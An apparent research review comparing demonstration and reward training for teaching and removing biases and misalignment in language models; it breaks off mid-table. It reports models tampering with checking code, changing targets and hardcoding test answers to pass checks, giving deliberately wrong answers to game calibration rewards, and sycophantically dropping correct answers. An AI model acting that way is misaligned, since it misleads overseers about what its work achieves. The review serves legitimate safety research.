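In the Llama model, DPO raised the preference for harm by 42 to 46 percentage points and SFT by 29 to 31. In the Qwen model, DPO raised it by only about 8 points and SFT by about 24. Which method had the larger effect therefore depended on the model, and testing only one model would have hidden this. Open models also differ in whether the effects of narrow training spread at all. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models.

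The result depends on the measure as well as the model. When Puri and Prakash had the models write their own answers to eight open-ended questions, 1.2% to 8% of the answers were misaligned after SFT, and none of 800 were after DPO. A model can give a harmful answer a higher probability than a sound one and still write neither. For example, DPO could lower the probability of a sound answer from 1% to 0.01% and that of a harmful one from 0.5% to 0.1%. The model would then be ten times as likely to give the harmful answer as the sound one, but would give it less often than before. A study of sunk cost should therefore measure what the models recommend in their own words, as well as which of two prepared answers they give a higher probability.

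Puri and Prakash mainly studied the reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and often supplies the scores for RL. They trained one built on Llama with the same pairs. Before this training, it never scored the harmful answer higher. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 86% of pairs from the seven untrained subjects, and after training on financial pairs, in 97%. The rates fell to 17% and 37% on pairs further from advice, which were built from the eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A control trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers scored the harmful answer higher in 9.5% of the advice pairs, so a little of the change came from causes other than the harmful content.

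Reward could therefore also spread a bias through the grader, if the grader in the reward arm is itself a trained model. A grader that learned to favour finishing business projects might also favour staying in unhappy relationships, and RL on a wide range of questions would then reward the bias in subjects nobody had chosen. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model against their biased reward models, so we don't know how much of the grader's wider bias the language model would learn. An experimenter can avoid this complication by scoring answers with a fixed rule.

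### A few cheating examples, then reward

In practice, demonstration usually comes before reward, and the two can interact. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) is a small test of this based on the Countdown number game, in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a space for the solution, and another with the code that checks the solution. It returns both files and is rewarded if the check passes, so it can either solve the problem or tamper with the files. A hidden calculation compares the solution with the original problem, and an answer that passes the visible check but fails the hidden one counts as cheating.

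Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini as demonstrations and kept the 15,599 that passed the visible check, as developers commonly do. o4-mini sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't find a solution, and about 1.2% of the remaining examples (fewer than 200) were cheats. After SFT on this set, the researchers trained the models with GRPO on 4,000 new problems, sampling eight answers per problem and rewarding those that passed the check.

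Without the SFT, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat during RL. With it, several of the others learned to as well. They still almost never cheated when RL began, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B soon started, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was cheating on 96.3% of problems by the end. Even with SFT, Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and the rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

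GRPO can reinforce a habit that is too rare to show up in most tests, which helps explain how so few examples could matter. If SFT brings a model's cheating rate to 1.2%, about 9% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one cheat. On a problem the model can't solve, a lone cheat is the only answer in its group that scores, so its adjusted score is about +2.6, against −0.4 for each honest failure.

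Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the cheating examples were responsible by removing them from the SFT data, repeating the SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and running the same RL. Cheating stayed near zero throughout. This is strong evidence that, at least in that model, demonstration introduced the behaviour and reward increased it. Demonstration alone seems to need far more bad examples. In Wang and colleagues' SFT experiments on mixed data, mild misalignment appeared when wrong answers made up 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. Cheating and misalignment are different behaviours, so the comparison is only suggestive.

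A further experiment varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed set of 2,000. Models trained on a larger share began cheating earlier in RL. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with shares of 5%, 10% and 20%. With the 5% share, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached 45% to 52% with the larger shares. The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. The 5% set contained only 100, fewer than the original set, yet Llama-3.2-3B had stayed below 20% with the original set, which also contained about eight times as many honest examples. Honest examples may protect a model against learning to cheat, since Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% after RL alone, three times its rate when RL followed SFT on data that were 95% honest.

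#### Two styles of cheating

Khalifa and colleagues compared how two of the models cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained by RL alone, changed the target every time it cheated. For example, given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target to 175. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained by SFT and then RL, rewrote the checking code to accept anything in more than 99.9% of its cheats. Because o4-mini's cheats had included this trick, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that demonstrations teach a particular way of cheating as well as the tendency to cheat.

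That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. Training updated all the weights of the smaller model but only LoRA adapters in the larger one. Either difference could affect which trick a model finds. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would allow a fairer comparison, since Khalifa and colleagues trained it both by RL alone and by SFT followed by RL.

The same confound affects their finding about sampling randomness. The larger model cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most probable next word, and on 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. The smaller model stayed at about 60% under both settings. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT followed by RL concentrates the model on one stereotyped response. Whatever the cause, a persistence study should use the same sampling settings for both arms, because the settings alone could otherwise produce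 a gap of 11 points.

#### Cheating on other programming tasks

To see whether the cheating spread, Khalifa and colleagues gave three models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. They showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another language model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether a solution was a cheat or an honest mistake. Its agreement with human judges, corrected for chance, was between 0.60 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The cheating rate was the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests.

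This rate rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B over the two stages of training, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after SFT and reached 17% after RL. On harder problems from LeetCode, the final rates were 10% to 14%. The models also cheated in a new way. One model, asked to sum the squares of a list, wrote code that returned 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9], and 0 for everything else. Countdown had taught the models to tamper with the files but had not taught them to memorise test cases, so they seem to have learned a general readiness to game the tests.

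The jump after RL doesn't prove that reward spreads cheating further than demonstration does, because after SFT the models hardly cheated even on Countdown, so there was little to spread. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the final rise in cheating was about 96 points on Countdown and 35 on HumanEval, a retained share of roughly 36%, although the two rates have different denominators. A fair comparison needs a model that reached 96% on Countdown through SFT alone, for instance by training on examples that nearly all show cheating. The shift in the inputs was also modest, since the HumanEval prompts kept the two-file layout and included a statement that only passing the tests counted.

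#### What the remedies cost

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one, called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training to use the loophole and removed that instruction afterwards, so that the model would associate cheating with the instruction.

| Remedy | Cheating | Honest success on Countdown | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild prompt against tampering | Below 20% | Settles near 40% | A sentence in the prompt |
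| Strict prompt against tampering | Below 20% | Falls to zero | A sentence in the prompt |
| Inoculation prompting | Near 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Drops early, then partly recovers | An instruction used only in training |
| Smaller reward for cheating | Below 20% | Recovers and keeps improving | A tampering detector throughout RL |
| Removing cheats before SFT | Near zero | About 78%, the highest | A correctness check on each example, once |

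Removing the bad examples worked best, but it prevents the habit rather than curing it. It also requires knowing which examples are bad. In Countdown, an exact calculation identifies them, but a dataset of business advice has no labels showing which examples contain the sunk-cost error.

The penalties reduced the reward for a cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Larger penalties worked faster and also reduced cheating on the other tasks, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. But a penalty has no effect in some groups of answers, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Suppose that four answers in a group of eight cheat and four fail honestly. If we ignore a small reward for correct formatting, the adjusted scores are +1 and −1 whether a cheat earns 1 or 0.25. A partial penalty therefore discourages cheating only in groups where some answer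 solves the problem. On problems the model cannot solve, a cheat still scores higher than an honest failure unless the penalty removes its whole reward.

### Side effects of training on good examples

A comparison that runs both arms for a single length of time can miss a difference that appears later. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics, using six different objectives, and measured what else changed. Every run used the same LoRA settings and learning rate and stopped after a fixed number of tokens. The objectives were SFT, DPO, inoculation prompting, SFT with a KL penalty, ORPO (which adds to SFT a term that favours a good answer over a bad one), and conditional fine-tuning (which puts a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt). None of these objectives trains the model on answers it generates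 during training, so the study has no on-policy RL arm.

One test measured how far the model agreed with statements typical of Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic people. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on mathematics, the training objectives gave similar results at small token budgets. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, agreement had risen under SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting but had not changed significantly under ORPO or the KL penalty. Learning from comparisons was therefore not enough to prevent the drift, since DPO, like ORPO, learns from them. The KL penalty result fits the idea that side effects depend on how far training moves the model from its starting point. On that view, on-policy RL would have fewer side effects if it moves the model less.

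This comparison calls for caution because DPO and ORPO were trained with unsafe answers as bad examples, which plain SFT did not use, so the methods did not have quite the same information. ORPO also learned the mathematics less well. Its accuracy at 800,000 tokens was 60.0%, against 73.5% for inoculation prompting, and it may have drifted less because it learned less.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also measured how often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safety training, succeeded against each model, but these results are less clear-cut. They report that SFT and DPO became the most vulnerable at large budgets. Averaged over all budgets on the mathematics data, however, the model with the KL penalty had the highest rate, at 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for SFT and 6.8% for ORPO. On the other three datasets, the rates for all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with error margins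 of nearly two points, so they cannot be ranked.

### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Researchers expect reward to spread a behaviour further than demonstration largely because of experiments on useful skills. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task. They started with SFT because RL needed a model that could already produce answers in the right format, then continued with either SFT or RL under one set of rules. During RL, the model received an outcome reward and could revise its answer after feedback.

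In the card game, the model had to write an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table shows success under the changed rules, measured per step for navigation.

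| Task | Before | After RL | After further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

In every case, RL improved performance under the new rules and SFT reduced it. RL gained only about three points on the card game, so the difference there comes mostly from SFT's losses. In navigation, the model lost almost all of an ability it had before SFT.

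Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the models were trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested with the numbers 1 to 4 instead. After ordinary SFT, success with the numbers was zero. Lin and colleagues then ran a test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scorer accepted only the old words. The Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time and the Llama model 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the instructions, because the instructions had been identical in every training example.

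To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied the prompts. Each training example gave the four commands new, randomly chosen names and explained them in the prompt. They also tried examples with worked reasoning instead of just answers.

| Training | Qwen: original commands | Qwen: numbers | Llama: original commands | Llama: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 91% | 91% |
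| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 99% | 43% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| RL after a short SFT warm-up | 90% | 69% | 43% | 28% |

SFT with both varied prompts and worked reasoning beat RL on nearly every test in the two tasks. Varied prompts were enough when only the names changed. When the face cards became 11, 12 and 13, SFT scored 6% to 7% with varied prompts alone and 86% with worked reasoning, while RL scored 76% to 80%. RL kept a clear lead in one case, the five-card version of the card game, where the Llama model scored 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT.

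Llama's low scores after RL on Sokoban are weak evidence about generalisation, because the model never learned the original task well. It kept 28 of its 43 points (65%) when the commands changed, while SFT on worked reasoning with fixed prompts kept 43 of 99 (43%). For Qwen, the two methods kept similar shares, 77% and 80%. By this measure, RL does at least about as well as SFT with fixed prompts, and SFT outperforms RL only when its prompts are varied.

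The worked reasoning makes the SFT result harder to interpret too, because it came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been trained with RL on each task. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 of its answers per problem and kept the correct ones, so their best SFT models were copying what another model had learned through RL. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on a skill in a form that generalises, but not that it could have done so without RL somewhere in the process. A matched test would also use the same varied prompts for SFT and RL. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that handle images and text, and proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the SFT data.

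A memorised bias might look durable on one test and absent on another. A model trained on demonstrations that all use one template might go on recommending "finish it" after the prompt tells it to disregard past spending, just as the Sokoban models went on writing "left" when the prompt asked for a number. Chu and colleagues would count this failure to adapt to new instructions as poor generalisation, whereas a persistence study would count it as a durable bias. The same model might show no bias on a question about a relationship, which looks nothing like the template. To test the first case, a study could easily adapt Lin and colleagues' trick test by changing the standard of judgement stated in the prompt and checking whether the model still answers by the old one.

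## Has the comparison been run on human-like biases such as risk attitude, overconfidence and sycophancy?

No published study appears to have taught a model a classic cognitive bias by both demonstration and reward and then run all three persistence tests on both resulting models: new kinds of input, counter-training and opposing prompts. Researchers have carried out parts of this design on several human-like biases. The closest work is on risky choice, where one team trained the same model on the same human decisions by SFT and by RL but did not test persistence. The main experiments on overconfidence compare rewards and RL algorithms and have no demonstration arm. For sycophancy and racial bias, most of the evidence comes from measuring models before and after training that was not intended to teach the bias.

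### Predicting what people choose

A risk-averse person prefers $40 for certain to a coin flip for $100 or nothing, although the flip is worth $50 on average. Economists usually treat this as a preference and not an error, so it counts as a bias only relative to a stated standard, such as maximising expected value.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, worked with 14,564 problems in which people had chosen between two options, some risky and some safe. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 13,102 of the problems to predict the percentage of people who chose each option, and kept the rest for testing. They used three methods with identical LoRA settings. Ordinary SFT copied text containing the correct percentages. A second form of SFT, borrowed from an earlier model called Centaur, learned only from the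 percentages and ignored the surrounding text. The third method was GRPO with 12 answers per problem and the reward

r = 1 − | predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B |.

If 71% of people chose option B and the model predicted 60%, the reward was 0.89. Predictions that did not add up to 100% received nothing, and a correctly formatted answer received up to 0.5 extra. The reward therefore gives partial credit for near misses, while SFT treats the number as text, with no built-in credit for coming close.

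The table shows the mean squared error on the test problems, for Qwen and for a smaller model that Zhu and colleagues trained in the same way.

| Model | SFT | Centaur-style SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0144 | 0.0155 | 0.0148 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.0162 | 0.0163 | 0.0526 |

For Qwen, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable. An error of 0.0148 means that predictions were typically about 12 percentage points off, compared with 26 before training. Most other studies lack two arms with the same held-out performance. The Qwen arms had this, although training was not stopped at a set performance level to make them match. The arms did not match for Gemma. SFT worked nearly as well as it had for Qwen, but the typical error after RL was still about 23 points. Zhu and colleagues think this is because Gemma's reasoning rarely included a calculation of expected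 values, so RL had little useful reasoning to strengthen.

They also checked whether the reward determined what Qwen learned. In one control, they replaced the human percentages with those of an imaginary population that always chose the option with the higher expected value. Qwen's written reasoning soon concentrated on computing and comparing expected values. It occasionally mentioned risk aversion, perhaps because the prompt still asked about people's choices.

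Another control comes closer to teaching an arbitrary bias. Its invented population preferred whichever option had fewer possible outcomes, regardless of the payoffs. The average reward rose towards 0.97, and the model referred to complexity more and more often. The score is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting 50% would earn 0.83 on a problem with one possible outcome against two. Still, the experiment shows that a graded reward can teach a systematic preference without example answers.

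One difference from a real test of bias is that the RL model reasoned at length before predicting, while the SFT models gave only the numbers. The untrained Qwen's error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212 when Zhu and colleagues gave it the RL model's reasoning, whereas reasoning elicited from the SFT models did not help. If the RL model's behaviour later proved more durable, its practice of reasoning before answering could be the cause, so a fair comparison would need SFT examples that include reasoning.

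The more serious difference is that the prompt cast the model as a psychologist estimating what other people would do. A model may be able to predict loss aversion accurately without being loss-averse, just as a psychologist can. Asking the trained models to choose for themselves would be an easy first step towards a full study, since models for both arms have already been trained.

### Changing the model's own attitude to risk

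Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained six open models to choose between lotteries as a person with a given risk attitude would. They generated pairs of lotteries and used a utility function, a formula for how much each sum is worth to an imaginary person, to work out which lottery that person would pick. They trained each model on these choices by SFT and by DPO, using six different utility functions. On new lotteries, the DPO model agreed with the imaginary person more often than the SFT model in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and utility function. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a moderately risk-averse person, agreement was 92.2% after DPO and 83.4% after SFT.

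Training also improved the models' agreement with the imaginary person, but putting up to 40 of that person's choices in the prompt did not. A plain instruction to be bold or cautious, however, had a large effect on a standard questionnaire about financial risk, where higher scores mean more risk-taking. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 44.6 with a bold one and 15.9 with a cautious one. Instructions could therefore shift the model's risk-taking, but examples did not get it to match a particular degree of risk aversion.

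Wang, Li and Chen also tested the DPO models under distribution shift. When choosing among four lotteries instead of two, the Llama model trained on the moderately risk-averse person still agreed with the target 77.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On a questionnaire covering several areas of life, the trained attitudes differed most for financial risks and much less for health, ethical and social ones. Wang, Li and Chen did not report these tests for the SFT models, so the results can't show which method spreads an attitude further.

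Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, compared methods under a much larger shift between training and testing. They studied risk aversion for safety reasons, since an AI system with bad goals but a strong aversion to risk might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on astronomically large ones. The model chose the safe "cooperate" option about 2% of the time before training, 70% after SFT and 52% after DPO. With activation steering, which adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal signals without changing its weights, it chose that option 39% of the time.

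SFT did better than DPO here, the reverse of what Wang, Li and Chen found. One study tested new lotteries of the same kind, and the other tested far higher stakes. The SFT examples also differed. Wang, Li and Chen trained only on the choice, while Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues trained on worked answers. Lin and colleagues had found that worked reasoning helps SFT carry over to changed rules. Neither study had an RL arm.

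The target in the second study was an agent with the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is the change in its wealth in dollars. For this agent, the coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, so it takes a certain $40 instead. But it prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. For very large gains the function is almost flat, so the right choice largely comes down to the option with the smaller chance of a bad outcome. A model could do well at astronomical stakes with that simple rule, without having learned the intended degree of risk aversion.

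Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used the same target and added a method that falls between demonstration and reward. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with traits such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and put one in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. A second copy answered open-ended questions without the description, and training moved its word probabilities towards those of the first copy. As in RL, the second copy learned from its own answers, but the training signal came from the first copy's probabilities instead of a score.

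For comparison, Dhoot and colleagues repeated the earlier SFT recipe, which used 1,000 worked answers, and the earlier DPO recipe, which used 600 pairs of answers. They then tested the models in four new formats, which placed the decision inside a longer task, required a tool call, replaced numerical probabilities with words like "likely", or asked the model to allocate money freely instead of choosing from a menu. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, against 46% to 57% for the models trained on the original format. With no menu, the SFT and DPO models often reverted to their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble.

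On two Gemma models, however, SFT and DPO matched or outperformed character training. The Qwen figures also somewhat overstate how well character training works, because they come from the best of 12 descriptions.

Some of the character-trained models were also too cautious. The character-trained Gemma-4-31B declined the favourable gamble on every test item near the point of indifference. Tests of risk aversion need such items because otherwise a model that always plays safe gets a perfect score. Tests of sunk cost need a version with nothing invested for the same reason. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, though none had been trained to.

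*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 models, found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increases risk aversion. If ordinary safety training has this effect, a risk-seeking bias would have to override earlier training while a risk-averse one would build on it, so the two might not be equally easy to remove.

### Overconfidence that comes from the algorithm

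A forecaster is overconfident if events they give a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that RL can produce this error even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. Their models predicted the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest for a model that states the true probability.

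The study compared GRPO with the older Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and with RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers in its group. It also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. One experiment used simulated events with known probabilities. The other had Qwen3-4B predict whether disturbing a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

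| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

In the simulation, standard GRPO drove the prediction to 99% for every event more likely than not and to 1% for the others. The problem didn't show up in accuracy, which depends only on whether a prediction is above or below 50%.

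An invented example shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, "80%" and "90%". The "90%" answer scores slightly better if the event happens and much worse if it doesn't. Without the division, its adjusted score is +0.06 if the event happens and −0.35 if it doesn't, which averages to about −0.02, so training favours the correct answer. With the division, the scores in a group of two are always +1 and −1, however large the difference between them was. "90%" then gets +1 four times out of five and −1 once, an average of +0.6, so training favours the overconfident answer.

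In larger groups the distortion is less extreme but in the same direction. Bereket and Leskovec found that it also reinforces itself, because more extreme predictions spread the scores further apart after a surprising outcome, and the division then shrinks the penalty for overconfidence even more.

A bias in the reward arm can therefore come from the algorithm rather than from what the experimenter chose to reward. Training one version of the arm with the division and one without would test for this. The distortion occurs only when the outcome depends on chance, so it would not arise in a sunk-cost experiment where a fixed rule always gives "finish it" the same score. It might arise if the reward were the profit of a simulated project. The same problem could affect counter-training, since standard GRPO could make a model more overconfident even when the experimenter was using an accurate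 scoring rule to reduce overconfidence.

This flaw could also be used to set up the comparison. In the reward arm, standard GRPO on chance outcomes would make the model overconfident as a side effect, and in the demonstration arm, SFT on overconfident forecasts could bring the model to the same calibration error. GRPO without the division, on the same data and reward, would serve as a control.

### Overconfidence that comes from the reward

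Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, kept the division out of all their training and varied the reward instead. Their models answered a question and stated a confidence c between 0 and 1. The simplest reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence. Another was

1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

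Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under the simple reward, it scores 0.6 points on average whether it states a confidence of 60% or 99%, so this reward doesn't discourage exaggeration. Under the second reward, it averages 0.36 points if it states 60% and 0.27 if it states 90%.

Tan and colleagues ordered eight such formulas from the least to the most severe in penalising overconfidence. After RL on three small models, confidence relative to accuracy broadly followed the predicted order, and the simple reward for correctness left the models most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, where many badly formatted answers distorted the results. RL may not have taught the overconfidence seen under the simple reward, since language models are often overconfident before RL and this reward does nothing to discourage it.

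The experiments also showed that a model can look well calibrated without becoming so. When the reward depended only on how well confidence matched correctness, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct almost never answered correctly. It could get the full reward by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. A milder version of the problem appeared when correctness was still rewarded but the penalty for miscalibration was twice as large as in the formula above. On questions the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right, a deliberately wrong answer then earns a higher expected reward than a real attempt. On a reading task with some of the source texts removed, accuracy on hard questions fell from 21.0% under the simple reward to 9.6%, and on easy questions from 62.7% to 53.0%. If counter-training used such a reward, the model would seem less overconfident when it had only stopped trying on difficult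 questions, so accuracy needs to be measured as well.

### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Shapira and colleagues used a formula to show that, for small amounts of optimisation, RL increases sycophancy if agreeable answers earn a higher average reward. They trace the higher reward to the people who compare answers, who may prefer an answer that supports the user or may share the user's mistake. The reward model then learns to favour agreement even if the comparisons cover both sides of an issue.

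One study tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a mistaken user higher than a correction. It used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to the model's answer. For each question, the study generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

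They then let the reward model pick the best of several ordinary answers. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more frequent on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less frequent on the rest, so a single average could hide both changes. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it started from. This work shows sycophancy increasing as a side effect of reward training and explains why, but it has no matched model that learned sycophancy from examples. The researchers derived a penalty that should stop the increase, but did not train a model with it.

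Sycophancy has sources other than preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 checkpoints from five model families. The checkpoints ranged from base models, which have had only their initial training on text, through SFT and DPO to the released versions. The paper distinguished deference, which is shifting towards a wrong answer suggested in the question, from capitulation, which is dropping a correct answer after the user objects, for instance with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

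Deference was already present in every base model, and a professor's suggestion shifted the models' answers more than an unreliable source's did. Capitulation was largely absent from base models, but every later checkpoint dropped its answers more often than its base model did. Those checkpoints include models with SFT but no preference training, so reward does not seem to be necessary for capitulation. This doesn't show that SFT examples of capitulation caused it, since nobody selected the examples to teach capitulation, and some may have come from models that had already had preference training.

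The study's method of measurement would be valuable in a two-arm experiment. Rates of changed answers mix the strength of a suggestion's influence with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separated the two by measuring the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, as a difference in log-probability, and then how much of that lead the suggestion removed:

push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion.

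A suggestion can change a model's answer only if it removes the original answer's entire lead over the suggested one. In an invented example, the original answer has a lead of 1 in a base model and a suggestion removes 1.5, so the answer changes. After further training, the lead is 4 and the same suggestion removes 2.5, so the answer stays the same even though the suggestion has more influence than before.

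A model trained by demonstration and one trained by reward could likewise have the same sycophancy rate for different reasons, one because suggestions affect it strongly and the other because it is less certain of its answers. Counter-training that only made both models more certain might then lower both rates without reducing the influence of suggestions. Yao and colleagues controlled for differences in certainty by sorting questions into five groups by the size of the original answer's lead and comparing within each group. When an objection named a specific alternative, most models trained beyond the base stage gave up answers with a large lead about as readily as answers with a small one.

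### Racial bias and the effect of earlier SFT

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) has the only result here about whether demonstration makes a bias harder to change later. It measures how strongly Llama 3 8B links personality traits and occupations with African American English compared with Standard American English. The score is the log ratio of a trait's probability after text in the first dialect to its probability after text in the second, so zero means no difference. For overt bias, the prompts name the racial groups instead of using dialect.

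They trained one copy of the model with DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They trained another copy with SFT on 100,000 general instruction examples, then with the same DPO. The table shows the average change in the scores during DPO, with the standard deviation.

| Association | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, dialect texts with the same meaning | 0.175 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.005 |
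| Traits, dialect texts with different meanings | −0.026 ± 0.201 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
| Traits, race named | −0.365 ± 0.232 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Occupations, dialect texts with the same meaning | −0.022 ± 0.074 | 0.077 ± 0.009 |
| Occupations, dialect texts with different meanings | −0.239 ± 0.309 | 0.081 ± 0.013 |
| Occupations, race named | 0.190 ± 0.796 | −0.025 ± 0.019 |

The changes varied much less after SFT on all six measures, and the average change was closer to zero on four of them. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. They also tried ORPO and RLOO without the SFT stage, and the general pattern of dialect bias remained with both methods.

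The conclusion about SFT goes further than the experiment supports. The SFT examples were general instructions and did not teach racial bias, so the result concerns a bias the model already had. The DPO data did not target that bias either, so the experiment tested whether DPO changed it incidentally, not the effect of training directly against it. The difference between the two copies may also have a simpler explanation. The copy without SFT still had to learn to behave like an assistant during DPO, and such a large change could have disturbed many associations at once. The copy with SFT had already made most of that change before DPO began.

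Measuring how far DPO moved each copy from its starting point, for instance by KL divergence, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the associations still shifted less after SFT when the copies had moved equally far, the case for calcification would be stronger.

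## Does the bias survive training against it?

Counter-training raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a bias lasts longer when a model learned it from examples or from rewards, which requires the two-arm design described earlier. The second is whether SFT or RL removes a bias better, which requires only one biased model, with one copy counter-trained by SFT and another by RL.

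Most of the experiments so far test ways to remove a bias. They can help a developer who has found one, but they don't show whether a bias learned from examples persists differently from one learned from rewards. Even if SFT removes a sunk-cost error that a model learned from examples, and RL does not, an error learned from rewards might respond in the same way or quite differently.

### Five ways of removing a demonstrated behaviour

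In experiments from 2026, researchers used SFT to plant three behaviours in each of three models, then tried five methods of removing each one. In each behaviour, the model picked a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question because of a hint in the prompt. The hint was a snippet of Python code that appeared to show which answer the grader would accept, a block of metadata that named an answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. Following the authority is a form of sycophancy. After SFT on questions with these hints, the models followed them at least 98.5% of the time.

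The counter-training used the same kinds of questions and hints but favoured the correct answer. The methods were SFT, DPO, two forms of RL (GRPO and PPO), and SDFT, a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from a version of itself. The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced the rate of following the hint, averaged over seeds where there was more than one. There are no SDFT results for gpt-oss-20b.

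| Hint | Model | SFT | GRPO | PPO | SDFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Code | Llama-3.2-3B | 93.3 | 53.1 | 49.7 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20b | 89.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | – | 1.0 |
| Metadata | Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
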